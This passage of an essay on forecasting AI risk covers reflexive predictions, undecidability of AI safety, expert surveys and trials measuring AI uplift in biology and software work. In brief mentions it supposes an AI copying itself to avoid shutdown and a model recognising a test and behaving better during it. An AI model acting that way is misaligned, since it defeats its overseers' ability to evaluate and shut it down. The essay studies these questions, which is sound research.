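The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe this regress in *Reflexive Prediction*. They had shown in 1954 that it does not rule out a correct published forecast, and Herbert Simon reached the same result for elections that year. Write p for the published forecast and R(p) for the probability of the event after publication. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, the difference must be zero at some value of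 p. A forecast of that value remains correct after publication.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a simple model that shows how this works. A candidate would win with probability q if nobody published a forecast, but a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home and makes the race closer:

R(p) = 0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)q, where ψ = 4(p − 0.5)²

If q is 90% and the forecaster publishes 90%, the true probability drops to about 64%. Publishing 64% raises it to 87%, and publishing 87% lowers it to 68%. But a published forecast of about 78% is accurate, because the true probability is then also about 78%.

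Palacio-Vera observes that to find that number, the forecaster would need to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in some otherwise well-behaved economies, a public forecast can be statistically correct only if it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity could easily fail in AI policy. Suppose a government will halt the release of a model if the published probability of a serious accident is 10% or more. The true probability is 20% if the release goes ahead and 2% if the government halts it. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 10% makes the true probability 20%, and any forecast of 10% or more makes it 2%.

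*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can stay calibrated on average even when R jumps, if they learn from many cases and choose their forecasts partly at random. In the example, a forecaster could publish 10% in five cases out of nine and 9.9% in the other four. Accidents would then happen in 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 10% overall, which is very close to the average forecast. Yet every individual forecast would be badly wrong. For the simplest check of calibration, Perdomo's formula requires about 6,300 cases before it guarantees an average error below ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and no government will make that many decisions about halting a powerful model.

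Perdomo also proves that a calibrated forecaster may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose investors believe whatever a famous forecaster says about a new technology, and their money makes its chance of success match the forecast. Forecasts of 50% and 100% would then both be perfectly calibrated, but people could know the outcome in advance only from the 100% forecast.

Forecasters can often avoid these difficulties with a conditional forecast. "20% if the release goes ahead, 2% if the government halts it" remains correct whatever the government does. Popper thought conditional predictions were the normal kind in science. He held that long-range unconditional predictions work for eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and that modern society is neither. The drawback is that the government will choose only one option, so nobody can check the forecast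 for the other.

The problem is therefore most serious for public, unconditional forecasts that people would act on, such as a forecast that a government will halt a release, or of a disaster that a warning might prevent. Grunberg and Modigliani exempted private forecasts, which nobody else can react to. Forecasts also don't affect a finished model's score on a given test.

### Why no general test can tell which programs are safe

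In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to safety. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever do harm. For any harmless program A, we could write a program B that runs A and then does something harmful if A stops. B does harm exactly when A stops, so checking B would show whether A stops. A checker that worked for every program would therefore solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so it cannot exist.

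Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Some programs are safe and others are not.
2. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe.
3. Therefore nobody can establish whether a particular advanced AI system is safe.

Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide whether every program has a given behavior, but it doesn't follow that a particular program's behavior is undecidable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses this limit of the theorem. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is easy to judge. Logicians can construct harder cases, such as a program that searches a proof system for a contradiction and does harm if it finds one. By Gödel's work, a consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove that the program searching it is safe. But nobody has shown that the safety of any real AI model is unprovable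 in this way.

Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), accepts that developers could design a particular system with the safety properties they want, but argues that in practice they will have to deal with an arbitrary one. Based on the share of AI researchers who are explicitly concerned with safety, he puts the chance that developers build the first general AI with safety in mind at 9% at most. A headcount is a poor guide, because a few companies with large safety teams might build the system. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, where it means that one procedure must work for all programs. A carelessly built AI is still a single system, which researchers can study for as long as they have access to it.

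*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) gives its own proof that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and concludes that developers should build guarantees into their models from the start. This is hard to do because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, current training methods optimise imperfect substitutes for what developers want.

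Real computers also have finite memory, and models accept inputs of limited length, so in principle someone could check a model's response to every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to check one by one. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, which means no known method is fast for every large network. The paper adds that some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

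An assessment can be useful without covering every input. If testers try a model on 30,000 randomly chosen user requests and it handles all of them safely, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 10,000 such requests. They would learn little about rare attacks or about a model that behaves differently when it notices a test. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for certifying the safety of all future systems, but whether a finished model would fail in a specified situation can be measured, even if nobody has done so.

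## The case for giving probabilities anyway

Forecasters can concede that nobody can derive the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases or theory. But governments and companies still have to decide what to do about AI, and every decision treats some risks as large enough to act on and others as too small. Forecasters want them to state the probabilities they are relying on openly, so that others can criticise the estimates.

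### Decisions already imply odds

Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and that the disaster it guards against would cost L units. If the precaution lowers the probability of the disaster by d, it saves d × L on average. It is therefore worth taking when

d > 1/L

For example, suppose outside audits of AI companies would cost $100 million and a serious accident would cost $1 trillion. L is then 10,000, so the audits are worth the money if they lower the probability of such an accident by more than 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Government officials who reject the audits as too expensive may insist that nobody can estimate the reduction, but their decision makes sense only if it is smaller than that. They cannot defend the decision with Knight's distinction, since he conceded that it has no bearing on what a person facing a single case should do.

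This argument needs less precision than Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. To defend the audits, someone has to show only that they would lower the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, not whether the risk is 1% or 3%. But the argument weakens as the loss grows. If L is a million or more, as it may be for human extinction, the decision depends on probabilities so small that no forecasting record could show which estimates are right. Almost any precaution then passes the test, but a tiny chance that it makes things worse is also enough to reject it.

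The inequality also assumes that a government should simply add up expected costs and benefits. If a state owes a justification to everyone it restricts, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it might refuse a ban that satisfies the inequality. The argument is more persuasive for public spending than for bans.

A forecast of the total risk does not reveal d, the amount by which a precaution lowers it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues make this complaint about most forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether their actions would change that chance, so the report recommends comparing forecasts under different policies. It also points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.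 They do, but they cannot prepare for every war, and they rely on at least a rough idea of the odds when choosing which ones to plan for.

### What numbers add to words

Hickman, then working for the forecasting platform Metaculus, pointed out in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that critics of probabilities make forecasts too, but in words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, consider policies that would do good even if the risk is "negligible". People understand such words very differently. In a test Hickman cites, 23 NATO officers gave widely varying probabilities for the same common phrases. Also, no outcome can prove someone wrong for calling a disaster "speculative".

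A series of probabilities can also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, one magazine reported that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and a broadcaster published an article saying that it would not. The combined forecast's Brier score improved from 0.44 on 15 December to 0.09 on 11 February, whereas nobody can calculate a score for "probably". A defender of the method chose this single example, so it illustrates the use of numbers without showing that they are usually accurate.

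Hickman also uses numbers to show what two people disagree about. One puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

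The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what this person started with. To be consistent, they could put the risk after an attack at no more than one in ten thousand. Hickman doesn't notice the error, but it strengthens the case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "remote" and "somewhat less remote".

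### Allowing for what nobody has thought of

People with similar views can still report very different probabilities if they make different allowances for their own blind spots. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Richard Ngo (2023) distinguishes inside-view norms, under which people report what their own model of the world implies, from Knightian norms, under which they first adjust that answer for flaws in the model that they cannot identify. Unlike Knight, Ngo thinks people can estimate the size of this uncertainty from how long they have studied a subject and how many of their predictions have succeeded.

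The question itself can be flawed. Ngo imagines someone a century ago asking whether humans will be extinct in 1,000 years, without having considered a future in which all humans are digital. The forecaster may also be unable to conceive of the true answer. Someone asked 200 years ago to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 could not have thought of computer science.

Ngo is mainly concerned about arguments in which one person says the risk of catastrophe from AI is 90%, the other replies that nobody can predict the future that well, and they never discuss the reasons. Ngo suggests that the first person should say instead that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. A listener can examine that claim regardless of whether they would translate it into a probability of 10% or 90%.

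The adjustment itself is simple to write down. If a person's model gives a probability p₁, the chance that the model is badly wrong is m, and the probability of catastrophe in that case is p₀, then the overall probability is

(1 − m) × p₁ + m × p₀

If a model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and has a 30% chance of being wrong, the overall probability of catastrophe is 63% if p₀ is zero, 78% if p₀ is 50%, and 90% if p₀ is 90%. Ngo admits that people, Ngo included, often count all of m as "no catastrophe", and calls this unprincipled. A commenter on Ngo's post similarly argues that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there are separate reasons to expect things to go well.

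Other commenters dispute how much Ngo's advice can achieve. One thinks the disagreement is often about how to reason under uncertainty, in which case more careful wording won't remove it. Another wants people who call a subject unpredictable to argue for that claim in steps others can challenge. For a game of pinball, for example, one can show how quickly errors grow with each bounce. This demand seems fair, and the arguments from future discoveries and from more capable agents meet it, although they prove less than their supporters hope.

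*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Suppose one side of a die has a star, two sides do not, and nobody knows about the other three. The "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. The gap between the two numbers represents ignorance, which a single probability of 50% would conceal. But a decision still depends on the threshold, 1/L. If 1/L is below 1/6 or above 4/6, the two numbers are enough to decide. If it lies between them, the decision-maker has to choose a probability within that range or follow some other rule.

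### Extrapolating trends

One of Ngo's commenters objects that intuitive estimates become reliable only with feedback, which is not always available. Some forecasters rely less on intuition by measuring how quickly the inputs to AI are growing, extending the trend, and modeling what those inputs will produce.

A minimal model of this kind has two parts. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models grows by a factor g each year, and that some ability requires K times as much as today. The ability arrives after

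ln K / ln g

years. If g is 4 and K is 1,000, that takes about five years. If K is really 100,000, a hundred times as much, it still takes only about eight. Large errors about the requirement therefore cause modest errors in the date, which is the best argument for this approach. Errors about growth matter more. If g drops to 1.5, because chips or money run short, the wait for K = 1,000 rises to 17 years. The model also assumes that computing power is what the ability depends on, and if it needs a new idea as well, the formula gives only the earliest likely date.

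Sarma and colleagues think some of these inputs help predict progress. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have been fairly regular. They also count investment as evidence because investors risk their own money, though investors also read the forecasts. According to their review, prediction markets and models based on computing power both give dates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

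Expert surveys have given later dates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. The second question also covers whether employers would use the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 69 years. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the second was 48 years earlier.

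Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge calibration, and that outsiders have not tested the influential models thoroughly enough. Trend models are also better suited to predicting dates than to estimating risks. Forecasters can measure the growth of computing power, but to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from it, they would also need to estimate how AI systems will behave and how people will respond.

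### Scoring a forecast before the event

A forecast for 2100 cannot be scored for decades. Hickman suggests judging people by their shorter-run forecasts about AI, and trusting them less if AI progress keeps surprising them. That is reasonable for forecasts a few years ahead. A good record to 2030 is weaker evidence that someone can forecast 2100, because the outcome then depends on systems and governments that do not exist yet.

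Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts immediately, by asking forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, explains why this might reward accuracy. If every team expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the obvious one for them all to choose. Karger and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning people to reciprocal scoring or to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

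The method cannot detect a bias that the forecasters share. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 1%, but everyone expects the typical forecast to be 5%. A forecaster who finds a good reason to believe 1% will score worse by reporting it than by saying 5%. Adding more forecasters does not help either. If each forecast contains a shared error b and an independent error of typical size s, the average of n forecasts has a mean squared error of

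b² + s²/n

If forecasters' shared and independent errors are both four percentage points, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the independent error to 0.4 points but leaves the shared error at four.

The experiment by Karger and colleagues doesn't remove this worry, because people can be unbiased about questions with known answers and still share a bias about AI. The score also depends on whose forecasts people have to predict. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so someone predicting the experts' answers would have given a much higher number than someone predicting the superforecasters'.

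Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a more cautious case for the method in *Improving judgments of existential risk*. They argue that it would save many lives in expectation even if it improved knowledge only modestly and only one to five years ahead. That claim is easier to defend than a probability for 2100, but less useful to anyone whose decision depends on 2100.

### Looking for early evidence

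Another way to make long-run forecasts checkable is to find events in the near future that ought to change them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report on the 22 participants, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The catastrophe in question was human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These were the groups and their median answers:

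| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
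| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The organisers recruited people who already disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not represent opinion in general. Misunderstanding explains little of why the groups' estimates moved so little, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had argued. The groups expected similar abilities from AI but differed much more about when and how disaster might follow.

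The participants proposed events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds, and they made forecasts about 33 of them. The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned expert, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

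Despite that small average, sceptics would become more worried if they saw dangerous abilities demonstrated. Their median probability for this METR finding was only 1%, so it adds little to the average. A low starting estimate also limits how much anyone can expect to raise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give themselves more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a one in ten chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

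Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued about which side should have changed its mind. The concerned experts gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps than the sceptics did. One reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to history. Another agreed that this probably explained the difference, but thought an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably a bad one. Both readers are partly right. Having to argue against history explains why the concerned side relies on theory, but it does not make the theory correct.

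The gap matters only for some decisions. Suppose both sides agree that a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, and value the loss at $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of world output and surely too low for the end of humanity. At the final medians, the sceptics should pay up to $12 billion for the precaution and the concerned experts up to $2 trillion. They would disagree about paying any price between those figures, but both should accept a billion-dollar programme of safety research. One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

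In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better early evidence. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were.

A question's informativeness is the amount by which a forecaster expects its answer to improve their logarithmic score on extinction. Write U for extinction and C for the event in the question. The value of information is

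P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

where

K(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

K is the average gain from forecasting q instead of p when q is right. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The forecaster would raise the risk to 28% if that happened, and so lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The formula gives 0.0104 as the value of learning whether it happens. Knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would be worth 0.50 to the same person, so the question is worth about 2.1% of the maximum.

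By this measure, the new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on existing forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3%. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%.

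The sample was only eight people, all of whom thought extinction unlikely and had taken part in the adversarial collaboration. Their opinions differed so much that for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing. The scores also depend on each forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who is wrong about AI may also be wrong about which evidence is informative. The highest-scoring event is a disaster, so forecasters would learn from it only after many people had died. The METR question is more useful in this respect because testers can look for the dangerous abilities before anyone is harmed.

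### Why disagreement is not evidence of chance

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a larger panel, which makes it possible to separate how unsure experts are from how much they disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts about matters such as the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist. For most quantities, each expert gave a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of answers and pooled the curves. If vᵢ is the variance of expert i's curve and mᵢ is its mean, then

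total variance = average of vᵢ + variance of mᵢ

The first part is each expert's own uncertainty, and the second is disagreement between experts. Across all such questions, the split was 49% to 51%. It was 53% to 47% for the share of working hours in 2030, and 41% to 59% for the share of new American drug sales in 2030 that come from drugs discovered with AI.

These figures don't establish that the 49% depends on chance or that the 51% means the future is open. Suppose two experts estimate how much faster a company's 500 engineers already work with an AI assistant. One says 10% and the other 40%, each with a standard deviation of five points. The variance within them is 25 and the variance between them is 225, so disagreement makes up 90% of the total. Yet the answer is already fixed, and the company could find it by timing its engineers. If a radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying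 within the hour, on the other hand, physicists would all say 50%, and the outcome would still be random.

An individual expert's uncertainty can also be ignorance. The research group AI Impacts reports this uncertainty separately from disagreement between experts, because the two tell readers different things. In its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating every task or occupation will be feasible by 2048, which reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty. The middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%, so they disagree widely.

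The source of the disagreement remains unclear, but people's professions explain little of it. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce.

Whatever the true value turns out to be, the experts' average squared error cannot be smaller than the variance between their means, because the average squared distance from a set of numbers to a point is smallest when that point is their mean. The experts expect a squared error equal to the variance within their forecasts. On the drug question, the actual squared error will therefore be at least 59/41, or 1.4 times, what they expect, even if the average of their forecasts is exactly right. Their ranges are too narrow as a group, unless the fitted curves misrepresent what they believe about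 extreme outcomes, which is possible because Murphy and colleagues had only three points from each person.

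## The case for measuring before forecasting

Forecasters sometimes disagree about things that somebody could check. People who test AI systems for a living, and some forecasting researchers, think this is common. The answer to "When will AI match expert virologists?" depends first on how good today's models are, which researchers can find out within months. On this view, they should do so before asking for forecasts, because a forecaster who is wrong about the present will probably get the date wrong too, even with a good sense of how fast AI is improving.

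In three cases, researchers collected forecasts and then measured the answer.

### A test that AI had already passed

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put this risk at 0.3% for 2028. Participants also said how their estimates would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The median expert thought the risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5% a year, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

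The median participant expected AI to match the best human team only after 2030. Because so much seemed to depend on this, the researchers ran a baseline study comparing AI models with the human teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models reached some of the abilities in the months after the survey. Participants may therefore have misjudged how models would improve over those months rather than what they could do on the day of the survey, but the median forecast was still at least five years too late.

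The two risk estimates show how much the experts' views depended on a quantity nobody had measured. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026, can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of passing by then. When they learn that AI has passed, they should raise their estimate to 1.5%.

The experts also thought precautions could undo most of such an increase. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

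### AI help in a wet laboratory

A model can do well on a written test without being much help to a person at a laboratory bench. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this gap to the one between memorising a driver's manual and driving a car. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial. Such a trial assigns people to groups by chance so that the difference between the groups shows the effect of the treatment.

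*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks were the core steps of a procedure for making a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models without their usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. The scientists who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

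Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe what 77 forecasters had predicted before they saw the results. These are the median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI group's rate divided by the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
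| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast of 27% was clearly too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The virologists overestimated how well the novices would do by the most, even though they knew the work best.

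The trial corrected beliefs about how hard the work is for novices, but it gives much weaker evidence on how much AI helped. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasts. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

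Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after they saw how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is close to the virologists' ratio, so the virologists may have best predicted how much AI would help, even though their absolute numbers were the least accurate.

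AI made a much bigger difference in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. The design was looser than the laboratory trial's, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and a few found some of the questions online.

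People in the two studies used many of the same models, so the models probably explain little of the difference in results. The question of how much AI helps novices with biology has at least two answers, and researchers needed a separate experiment to find each one.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results of the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so the convergence can't all be attributed to the trial.

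The starting figure of 0.3% is oddly low. Parry and colleagues first surveyed these people after o3 had matched the virologists, and the experts in the earlier study had said that such a result would mean a risk of 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the later survey had different participants and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but it suggests that people may revise their estimates less than they say they will, or that they don't always hear about a measurement.

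### Experienced developers who expected to be faster

The third case concerns software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

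| Who estimated | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, before the results | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, before the results | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is 2% to 39%. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result this far from zero about three times in 100. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a threshold of one in 200 for new causal claims, which the slowdown does not meet. Yet even the developers' modest forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% lies far outside the interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that the forecasts were wrong for this group than that AI slowed the developers down.

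Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work. These developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add, and they used tools from early 2025. A beginner, or someone starting a small new project, might have gained a lot.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged only how AI affected their speed, and they still misjudged it after using AI throughout the study. A company therefore can't rely on its engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI.

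### Errors in both directions

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices and developers. If they had always erred in the same direction, organisers could have corrected for it, for example by moving every predicted date a few years earlier. Here, that correction would have improved the virology forecast and made the other two worse.

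One possible explanation is that people underestimate what models can do alone on written questions and overestimate how much they add to people's practical work. Three cases are too few to establish this, and they became well known partly because their results were surprising. They show that forecasts about AI can be badly wrong in either direction, but not how often this happens.

The forecasts were still useful. Williams and colleagues learned from their survey that the virology test mattered enough to justify a baseline study. In the other two cases, people had recorded their expectations before they knew the results, so nobody could later claim to have known all along. Most people who want measurement first still want forecasts, and some collect forecasts themselves.

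### Whether a test captures what matters

Critics can object that researchers measure what is easy to measure. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Anyone who judged the danger by that score alone would have expected novices with AI to do far better in the laboratory than they did.

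The laboratory trial was narrow too. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately, not as one continuous project, so the trial could make a real attempt look easier than it is. It could also understate how useful AI is to determined people, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. The trial also did not cover the danger that AI might help teams of experts design new weapons. The METR post predicts that trials of that will be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

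Software researchers don't agree on what to measure either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence supports no simple claim that holds everywhere. The guidelines for randomised trials likewise advise readers to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of model, people and task.

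This objection is correct, but it also applies to forecasts. Someone who forecasts the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic also has to reason from test scores and trials, or without evidence. A trial closer to the real activity at least reduces the number of guesses they have to make. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded. The median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters thought a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk in the world.

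Researchers cannot check that last step by experiment, because the only direct test would be a series of real attacks, so it remains a forecast however many trials they run. When they test how a model behaves, the model may also recognise the test and behave better during it.

### Results that age

AI companies launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that the trial's result is already out of date. They studied participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for one of the core tasks, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, often because the AI had given the others bad advice. Twelve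 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implies.

Lack of practical skill was thus a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat could find a larger effect. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry's survey expected little change. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overestimated the effect of AI before seeing that result and underestimated it afterward.

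The usual reply is to repeat the measurement. The METR post proposes a large trial about twice a year, with quicker tests on each new model in between. Once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model is fairly easy. Part of the old result also stays useful. The success rate of novices with only the internet should change more slowly than the models do, and people disagreed widely about that rate before the trial. The post limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't strengthen the safeguards if a trial six months later shows they are too weak.

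Repeating the trial with developers proved difficult. METR (2026) began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

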